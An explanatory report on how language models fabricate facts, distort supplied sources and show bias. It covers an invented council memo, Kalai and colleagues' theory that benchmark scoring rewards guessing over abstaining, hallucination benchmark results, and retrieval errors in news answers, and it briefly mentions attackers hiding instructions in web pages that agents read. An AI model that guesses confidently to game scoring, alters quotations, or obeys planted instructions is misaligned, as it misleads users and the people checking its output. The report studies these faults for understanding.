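# Fabrication, misrepresentation and bias in language-model output, and how rapid adoption affects the risk

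## Three faults in generated text, and the claim that adoption makes them worse

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text in answer to a written request. People use these programs to draft letters, summarise documents, write software and answer questions. By early 2026 almost a billion people used general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The text is fluent and often correct, but it sometimes contains claims with no basis, distorts a source, or treats people differently for reasons that should not count. How often that happens is a separate question from whether rapid adoption makes it more dangerous.

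An invented memo can show all three faults at once. Suppose that a manager at a town council asks an AI assistant for a short note to colleagues, attaches an expert report and a staff file, and sends out the result unchanged:

> To: Customer services team
> Subject: Trial of the AI drafting tool
>
> From March the new tool will write our routine replies to residents. Halloran and Pruitt (2024), in the *Journal of Municipal Correspondence*, found that such tools cut drafting time by 41%. The attached international report on AI safety concludes that AI systems are now reliable enough to work without human review. Adaeze Okafor has asked to lead the trial. She has six years' experience here and is a dependable colleague, though she may need support in a leadership role.

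Halloran and Pruitt wrote no such article. This is fabrication, meaning output that states as fact something with no basis, such as an invented case, reference or event. A checker can find it with a lookup, which takes a few minutes and no knowledge of the subject. But a link that opens a real, unrelated paper can mislead a checker in a hurry. Robin Emsley, a psychiatry journal editor, recounts in *ChatGPT* (2023) that he asked ChatGPT for studies of one brain region and received five references. Three were untraceable, and their identifier numbers opened unrelated publications.

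The safety report in the memo does exist. We can take it to be the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems have generally become more reliable, so a reader who skims it might think it supports the memo. But it also says that no combination of methods ensures the high reliability that critical domains require, which is hard to reconcile with dropping human review. The memo's sentence is a misrepresentation, which is output that distorts a real source through a wrong summary, a false quotation, a citation that does not support the claim, or a misleading omission. Checking that the source exists will not reveal this fault. Someone has to open the source and compare its meaning with the claim, and to catch an omission they must read beyond the passage that the memo relies on. Emsley also found this fault when he asked about studies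 he knew well, including his own, and got answers that were plainly wrong. He thought that false references had drawn most of the attention because they are the easiest to detect.

The sentence about Okafor passes both checks. It cites nothing, and "may need support" is an opinion that a fair manager could hold. But suppose the manager submits the same request and file under the name Claire Bennett, and the new memo describes an experienced colleague who is ready to lead. Bias is a systematic difference in output that depends on a trait, such as sex, race, dialect or viewpoint, that should not matter to the task. A reader cannot detect it from a single memo, and even one pair of memos does not establish it, because two runs of the same request can differ by chance. The checker has to change only the name, repeat this over many files and names, and compare the results, a method called a paired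 audit.

A paired audit also can't show which description is accurate, only that the two differ; perhaps the output is fair to Okafor and too generous to Bennett. NIST, the US standards body, discusses a version of this problem in a footnote to its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). Harm has to be measured against a baseline, and when the harm is a gap between groups, people disagree about what the baseline should be. NIST chose examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would with no AI system at all. This sensibly avoids the argument, though it leaves out cases where the system is biased but still less biased than the manager.

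### How the text comes about

A language model has at its core a neural network, a very large mathematical function. The function takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. This choice usually involves some chance, so two runs can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that low values keep the output close to the most probable wording, while high values bring more variety and more risk of error.

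The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. Developers set these in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues a text in the manner of those it was trained on. According to NIST's guidance, this kind of prediction can produce both accurate and inaccurate statements.

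Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it on selected examples of good answers. They may also have people compare outputs and reward the model for producing the kind they prefer, or, for mathematics and code, reward it for correct answers. Much recent progress has come from training models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers call these models reasoning systems.

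A model on its own cannot look up sources. In retrieval, software adds the text of documents or search results to the request, and the model generates its answer from both. The manager who attached the safety report was doing a simple version of this by hand. Retrieval gives a checker something to compare the output with, but it does not guarantee a faithful answer, since the memo distorted the report even though the manager had supplied it.

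Products also add other parts. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access, so an error rate measured on a model alone may not apply to the product that a council buys. To build an agent, developers also give a model tools, such as a browser, a memory and control of a computer, and software that lets it work through a series of steps towards a goal. An agent given the manager's task might search for studies, write the memo, send it and book the start date, which would leave people fewer chances to step in before the mistake took effect.

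### Rival words for the same faults

Most people call the first fault hallucination, but in early research the word described text that misrepresented a given source. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the term later spread to false statements about the world and then to conflicts with instructions or logic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to "plausible yet incorrect statements" that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer or stating that it does not know, and a response such as "I am not sure" warns the reader.

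Kim and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. They audited papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences, and only 35% defined it that way. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore count different things, and each is hard to interpret without its definition.

Psychiatrists object to the word "hallucination" for a separate reason. In their field it means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no senses. They prefer "confabulation", the production of a false memory without intent to deceive. De Boer and colleagues agree about text, but they find "hallucination" more fitting for speech-recognition software that inserts words nobody spoke, because that software does misread a signal. Both words are still metaphors from psychiatry,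 as *Confabulation* (2024) acknowledges, and they liken a program to a patient.

NIST adopted "confabulation" for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". Its definition includes output that diverges from the input or contradicts an earlier statement, so it covers both the invented article and the misread safety report. This is convenient for a regulator that wants one heading, but less convenient for a checker, because the two errors have to be checked in different ways.

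Two papers also give "confabulation" nearly opposite technical meanings, so their results on it are not directly comparable. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word for wrong answers that are arbitrary. For example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right protein variant as the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that persist under every rewording and setting they try. Under their definitions, the sotorasib error would be a "semantic illusion", because some attempts recover the correct answer.

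The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech that misrepresents what the speaker is up to. Such speech "need not be false", he stresses in a passage reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Some philosophers have applied the term to language models because they consider the models indifferent to truth. On that view, a correct answer deserves the label as much as a wrong one, so the term cannot be used to count errors. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that the argument has implausible consequences and is incoherent in its wider aims, and that its rhetoric harms education by getting in the way of teaching sensible use.

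That leaves "fabrication", which about 40% of researchers preferred in a study that Kim and colleagues cite. Emsley took the term from the US government's definition of research misconduct, which separates fabrication, the making up of data or results, from falsification, their alteration or omission. This report separates fabrication from misrepresentation in roughly the same way. But some commenters told NIST that "fabrication", too, attributes human characteristics to a machine, and in ordinary English a fabricator is a liar. The medical review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* defines fabrication as the creation of sources, data, documents or testimonies that do not exist, with no implication of human-like intent to deceive. In that sense, the word describes the output and leaves open what happened inside the model, which a lookup can reveal little about.

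The intent of the people involved does matter. NIST distinguishes misinformation, which people can produce or spread unintentionally, from disinformation, which is meant to deceive or harm. If the manager had asked for a fictitious study to win over a sceptical team, the memo would have been disinformation, but it might have read exactly the same, so readers cannot tell which it is from the text alone. Attackers can also cause errors on purpose, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read. The three faults discussed here are those that arise when everyone involved wants a correct and fair document.

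### Four claims about adoption

The statement that risk grows as use spreads contains at least four claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The simplest way adoption increases the risk is that more use produces more errors, unless the error rate falls as fast as use grows. If the share of wrong answers drops by half while people ask three times as many questions, the number of wrong answers rises by half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that hallucinations have generally become less likely, and that deployment has greatly increased, partly because the systems have become more reliable. A rising number of errors is therefore compatible with a falling error rate, and doesn't show that the tools are getting worse. People also make mistakes, so where a model takes over work that a person used to do, the relevant number is the difference between the model's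 errors and the person's.

A stronger claim is that rapid adoption outpaces checking and so increases uncaught errors, meaning errors that pass every check and that someone then uses. An assistant can write the council's memo in seconds, but reading the safety report takes as long as before. Trust may add to the problem through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. NIST warns that people may over-rely on generative AI partly because it is becoming more reliable. If so, checking could weaken while accuracy improves. Tests of model accuracy cannot settle the claim. Testing it requires measuring what checkers catch, repeatedly, as use grows. The claim would be false where checks, including automatic ones, grow as fast as use.

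Shared models might also make errors coincide. Suppose Okafor applies to fifty councils that all use the same model to summarise applicants. She could get the same lukewarm sentence fifty times. Fifty managers with prejudices of their own might treat her no better on average, but if one misjudged her, she would still have a chance with the next. NIST calls many institutions' reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture". The danger it describes is correlated errors, where different models or users tend to be wrong about the same cases and so don't correct one another. The total number of errors need not change, so studies have to measure how much the errors overlap. They have to do this both for models and for the people whose judgment the models replace, since human prejudices can coincide too.

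The remaining claim is that models' errors return to them as input. Suppose the council posts its memo online, and another office's assistant retrieves the page and repeats the 41% figure. Anyone who quickly looks up Halloran and Pruitt will now find two official documents that cite them. Developers may also collect such pages to train the next model, a prospect that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls a "vicious cycle". NIST describes a related danger, model collapse, in which a model trained too heavily on machine-made text loses some of the original variety in its output. This is a different process from the spread of a particular error, so producing model collapse in a laboratory would not show that a false reference is passing from one memo to the next. Researchers would have to trace particular errors through later documents to show that.

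## How a model comes to invent facts

How far developers can reduce invented facts depends on what causes them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace them to two stages of development. Pretraining leaves a model prone to error wherever facts follow no pattern, and developers then compare models on tests that reward guessing. In November 2025 the researchers asked three popular models what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

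### From writing text to judging it

Writing only valid text is harder than telling valid text from errors, and Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into an inequality. They set up a labelling test. Half of its texts come from the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a text valid when its probability is above 1/|E|, and erroneous otherwise. The share of wrong labels is the misclassification rate. The model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice as high. In full:

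generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E| and how often those texts appear in the data.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Errors fill half the test and share that half equally, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. An error that the model rates above the line of 1/|E| is therefore generated at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

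The other kind of wrong label occurs when the model gives a valid text too low a probability. Suppose such texts make up 10% of the training data, and so 5% of the test. If δ is near zero, about 10% of the model's own output also comes from below the line. Nearly all of that 10% must be errors, because each valid text below the line has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are few valid texts compared with errors.

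The bound can be very tight, as an example with one birthday shows. Suppose the training data never gives a certain person's date of birth, and the model never abstains and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the line is at 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 is just below it. The rule therefore labels every date an error. That is correct for the wrong dates and incorrect for the true one, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. No date is above the line, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

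A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the inequality allows for this through δ. The model puts all its probability on a reply that, in this example, never appears in the data, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero, where it rules nothing out. The theorem holds for every language model, but it is only informative when δ is small.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the texts above the line too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its prediction error, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose average forecast must match the fraction of days it rains. Post-training can break this match. They think a finished assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should abstain where a faithful imitation of the training data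 would supply a date. The result is therefore a lower bound for pretrained models and doesn't make fabrication inevitable in the products that developers build from them.

The ratio |V|/|E| must also be small for the bound to be useful. It is small for birthdays, but it is 1 when a question has only one right and one wrong answer. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions of that kind.

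The link to classification is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. Spelling follows rules that a good model can learn, so pretrained models seldom misspell. Counting letters also follows a rule, but the task is harder for models because they process tokens instead of letters. A poor design can force errors. An older kind of model, for example, predicted each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot favour "her mind" over "his mind". On an even mix of that sentence and its male counterpart, it must be wrong at least half the time. Birthdays follow no rule that a model could learn, so a better design would not help.

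### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate that a pretrained model's minimum error rate is about the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once in the notebook, Turing's estimate gives the next sighting about a 20% chance of being a species not yet recorded. Having many one-off sightings means that the watcher has not yet seen every species. In the same way, having many birthdays that appear only once in the data suggests that many more are missing from it.

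The errors in the proof fall on facts that never appear in the training data, not on facts that appear only once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains why. The output of training cannot depend on an answer missing from the data, so the proof can treat the missing birthdays as if they were chosen at random after training, and no algorithm can predict those better than chance.

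The supplement also describes an algorithm whose error rate comes very close to the floor. It memorises every answer in the data, including those that appear only once. When a question has no answer in the data, it abstains at the same rate as in the data and otherwise picks an answer at random. So the floor could not be much higher for a calibrated model.

The 20% is approximate because the exact bound subtracts two terms from it. The first is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, which is about half a percentage point for birthdays. The second shrinks as the training data grows. With 100 million training examples it is about 1.5 points, which leaves a floor of 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. With a million examples it is nearly 12 points, and the floor falls to about 8%. The bound also assumes that each fact can be written only one way and that the training examples resemble the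 questions people later ask. Kalai and colleagues concede that the second assumption is unrealistic, and they expect higher error rates where it fails. Miao and Kearns (2026), whose experiments they cite, largely corroborated the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and errors.

The theory fits the observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear over and over in training data. Dates from an obituary or details from the minutes of a town meeting may appear once or not at all. But the theory fits invented references less well. Authors, journals and libraries repeat the titles of published work, so few titles should be one-offs, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but the one-off result does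 not establish it, because it only gives a minimum for one cause of error, and other causes can add to it.

Cleaner data would not remove the floor, because the proof already assumes that the data contains no falsehoods. Adding many examples of "I don't know" would not remove it either, because a calibrated model would match their overall frequency and still produce dates in the rest of its answers. To do better, a model has to abstain on the particular questions it can't answer, and developers have to want that behaviour enough to train for it.

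### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give them little reason to abstain when they don't know an answer. A typical benchmark awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday, so a model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays should score about three points and make about 997 false statements. A model that abstains every time scores zero and ranks lower.

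Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent evaluations from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations can earn 5 or 6. SWE-bench, a popular programming test, scores a faulty repair the same as a statement that the model could not find a repair. Developers use scores like these to choose data, training methods and finished models, so they can unintentionally produce models that guess rather than express uncertainty.

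Accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and its GPT-5-mini on only 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on nearly two thirds of them. GPT-5-mini was less accurate because it guessed less. When both models were told to make their best guess, it was right on 21.8% and o4-mini on 20.2%.

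Schools have long dealt with guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L. A model should therefore answer only when p exceeds the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the threshold is 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, so answering is better. A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

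No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Expanding an acronym incorrectly usually does little harm, but giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each test question includes its own scoring rule. The model can then adjust how much it guesses, as a student does when they know how an exam will be marked.

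### What a stated penalty changed

To see how scoring affects the case for a safer design, the researchers ran SimpleQA on four models in February 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each model with and without a consistency check, in which the model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer; otherwise it abstains. This can catch an arbitrary guess, which is likely to change between attempts, but not an error that the model repeats.

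The table shows the results. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be a point out.

| Model | Correct: without → with check | Wrong: without → with check | Correct when told to guess: without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% |
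| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% |

When the question included no scoring rule, the check cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude. It also removed some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it every time. For GPT-5, the check lowered the share of wrong answers by 30 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 7.

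Once the question stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, abstaining would have been pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in the last column come from that choice and don't show that a model can abstain without losing correct answers. Kalai and colleagues could fairly reply that this is the advantage of an open rubric, since a system can switch procedures only if it has information about which one the test rewards.

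Stating the scoring rule in the instructions also helped, even without the check. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. By that measure, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. For Grok, this gain was about as large as the one from the check. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed to guess, because the answers it had been withholding were often right.

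But the models responded much less well to high penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. This suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. A model also needs a usable estimate of its own chance of being right, which a scoring rule does not supply.

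The experiment has other limits. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so it is weak evidence of which of the four models is best. The check also needs at least three runs of a model, while an ordinary answer needs one. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. The results show which design a changed test would favour, but not whether developers will adopt such tests or whether models trained on them will abstain properly in ordinary use. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which competes on these leaderboards, but they have published their code, so anyone can rerun the comparison.

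### Wrong answers and missing answers

At least one widely used benchmark already penalises guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without web search or other tools. Another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

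The company publishes three main figures from these grades, and they are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it runs from −100 to 100. It applies the penalty of 1 from the derivation above, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is over 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions.

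Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest setting. If the net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is 12 divided by 21, or about 57%. The remaining 9% of questions are partial answers and abstentions.

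When Fable 5.2 gives a full answer to one of these questions, the chance that the answer is false is about 13% (roughly 12 of every 91), not 57%. The questions are difficult by design, and everyday requests may be much easier.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a later version correctly answered the 9% of questions that Fable 5.2 doesn't answer or only partly answers, and nothing else changed. It would be right on 88% of questions and still wrong on 12%, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because every remaining failure would be a wrong answer.

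Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting, have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. Whatever their accuracy, they can be wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But they must also give fewer correct answers than Fable 5.2. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini configuration can have scored higher than that. With a hallucination rate of 4%, their accuracy can be no more than about 66%. On at least a third of the questions, then, these models would not give a correct answer, and would nearly always abstain or give a partial answer instead.

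Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose one of the Gemini models answers 60% of the questions correctly and about 1.6% wrongly, which is consistent with these figures. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it scores about 58, behind Fable 5.2's 67. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 drops to 43 and the Gemini model only to 55. Someone looking for ideas to check later might prefer Fable 5.2, while someone who will act on the answer might prefer the Gemini model.

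A model can have a low rate without being very large or knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters (weights), has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. By comparison, xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, according to Elon Musk. A small model cannot store many facts, but developers can evidently train it to abstain when it lacks them. This supports the point that a finished model's rate can be lower than the minimum implied by pretraining.

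### A year of change

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three of the models it had tried gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly, but still only four of 40 models scored above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, a little under 30%, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) put the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at more than three times that.

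The best net score has since risen from 13 to 67, and the lowest hallucination rate has fallen from almost 30% to 4%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the question set changed in between. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so the change probably hides some of the progress in net scores.

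Developers have made that progress partly by building models that can answer more questions correctly. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a record on the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to high accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. (Claude Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the questions for it, so the record does not reflect Fable 5 alone.) Developers have also built models that guess less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gain in overall capability scores to fewer hallucinations.

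A model can score higher on a benchmark such as AA-Omniscience while making more false statements. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on it than Opus 4.8, but it also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. For example, if Opus 4.8 had been right on half of the questions and wrong on 18%, the reported changes would make Opus 5 right on about 59% and wrong on about 20%.

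The incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticise have also shifted a little. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its main index of model capability, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Developers care about this leaderboard, so they have a reason to reduce guessing.

These figures describe what a model can produce from its weights alone, but many products can also search the web. Search supplies facts the model didn't learn in training, but the model still needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" that plainly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a software standard. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Other questions have no answer online, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. A test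 that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing on those questions.

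## How a model distorts a source it has been given

Retrieval removes one of the main causes of invented facts. If the text supplied with a request includes someone's birthday, the model does not have to produce the date from its weights, and the document makes the right date by far the most probable one. But the model still draws on its training as well as on the document, so it can change a fact it has been given. Unless developers add a separate check, nothing compares the finished sentence with the document.

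To see where the changes can occur, suppose a council's files contain the final report of a trial of balance classes. The trial followed 212 people aged over 75, and those who went to at least ten classes had 18% fewer falls over six months than those who went to none. Results for people with dementia were unclear. The lead researcher wrote, "We would want a larger trial before anyone funds this nationally." A council officer asks an assistant whether balance classes prevent falls.

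Before the model runs, search software typically cuts the files into passages, scores each one against the question and adds the best matches to the request. The same folder holds an interim report, which reported a 30% reduction after three months, and the software may fetch that passage instead of the one in the final report. If it fetches both, the model may merge them into a 30% reduction over six months, which neither report found. A short answer may leave out the participants' age and the number of classes. The model may reword the researcher's caution as "A larger trial would be useful" but still present it as a direct quotation. It may also link to the final report after a sentence about savings for hospitals, which the report never discusses.

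A lookup would not reveal any of these faults, and a search of the files for "30%" would find the figure. The officer would have to read both reports closely enough to notice that it belongs to a different period. Journalists who did this kind of checking for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, said a single answer could take them several hours.

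### When the software fetches the wrong text

For short factual questions about the news, most errors arise before the model writes anything. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which researchers put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC stories to six chatbots. The three best systems answered 94% to 96% correctly. The six gave 1,497 wrong answers in total. In 39% of these, the system had failed to find relevant text, and in another 33% it had found a different source on the same topic and answered from that. When a system found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer.

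In one test question, researchers asked a chatbot what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot retrieved an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and it answered 10%. The researchers marked this wrong because it differed from the BBC's figure, though it matched the page the chatbot had retrieved. Such answers gave readers little or no sign that the source had changed. Accuracy on the Hindi questions averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five BBC services. Because the models read Hindi well, Stanford HAI attributes the gap to search systems that index too little Hindi journalism.

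The software can also fetch an outdated page. When the BBC asked Copilot in 2025 whether to worry about bird flu, the answer included a vaccine trial "underway in Oxford", which came from a 2006 BBC article. If finding the right text is the weak point, using a well-kept collection of sources should help. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls this approach the most promising one for automated fact-checking.

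But multiple-choice questions can reveal only some of the faults, because a model that picks from a list cannot drop a qualification or reword a quotation. When the Stanford researchers asked for free answers instead, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

### When passages merge and qualifications disappear

A model is especially likely to merge sources when a story is moving fast, because articles from different days describe different situations. In May 2025 a Dutch broadcaster asked Copilot who the pope was. The answer named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. A model can also keep all the important words from a source but change how they relate. Gemini's answer to a Lithuanian broadcaster described US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against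 fentanyl trafficking.

The most detailed evidence on lost qualifications comes from summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened a conclusion by applying a result to a whole category of people instead of those studied, moving a finding from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into advice.

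Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts, and 80 when the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies. For the three worst models, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, broad conclusions were more common in the summaries than in the originals by 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the test. Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

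Experts had summarised 100 of the clinical articles for a medical newsletter, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

The measure is strict, however. A change from "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" counts as an overgeneralisation, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording. A change of tense alone would seldom mislead a doctor, but the most common change was from a quantified statement to an unquantified one, and a reader who sees "patients improve" cannot tell whether most patients in the study improved or only a few.

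The tests ended in March 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models, but newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Developers can change this setting, but chat users usually cannot.

Scientists' own writing may be becoming less cautious too. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" hardly changed. The drop is consistent with models removing caution from researchers' drafts, but a change in the field's habits could also explain it. If an abstract has already lost its caution, even a faithful summary will overstate the result.

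Models also drop qualifications when they answer ordinary civic questions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results of a 2026 benchmark by Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity. Every day for ten weeks, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots. They marked the answers to 22 of the questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several models gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK. A reader in Scotland could check such an answer against a government page for England and miss the error, because the two would match.

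### Altered quotations and citations that do not fit

Readers take quotation marks to mean exact words, but a model generates quotations the same way it generates other text, so it can replace the original words with a likely paraphrase. The EBU study found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained any. During a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the BBC reported a union leader's objection to "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity's answer, under the heading "Key Quotes", quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". A hurried reader might accept this version, but compensation is only one way to mitigate a pay cut. The same answer included two quotations that the evaluators could not find anywhere, so retrieval had not prevented fabrication.

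A model can also quote a remark accurately but attribute it to the wrong person. ChatGPT's answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster credited President Zelensky with a remark by one of his ministers, although the cited page correctly named her as the speaker.

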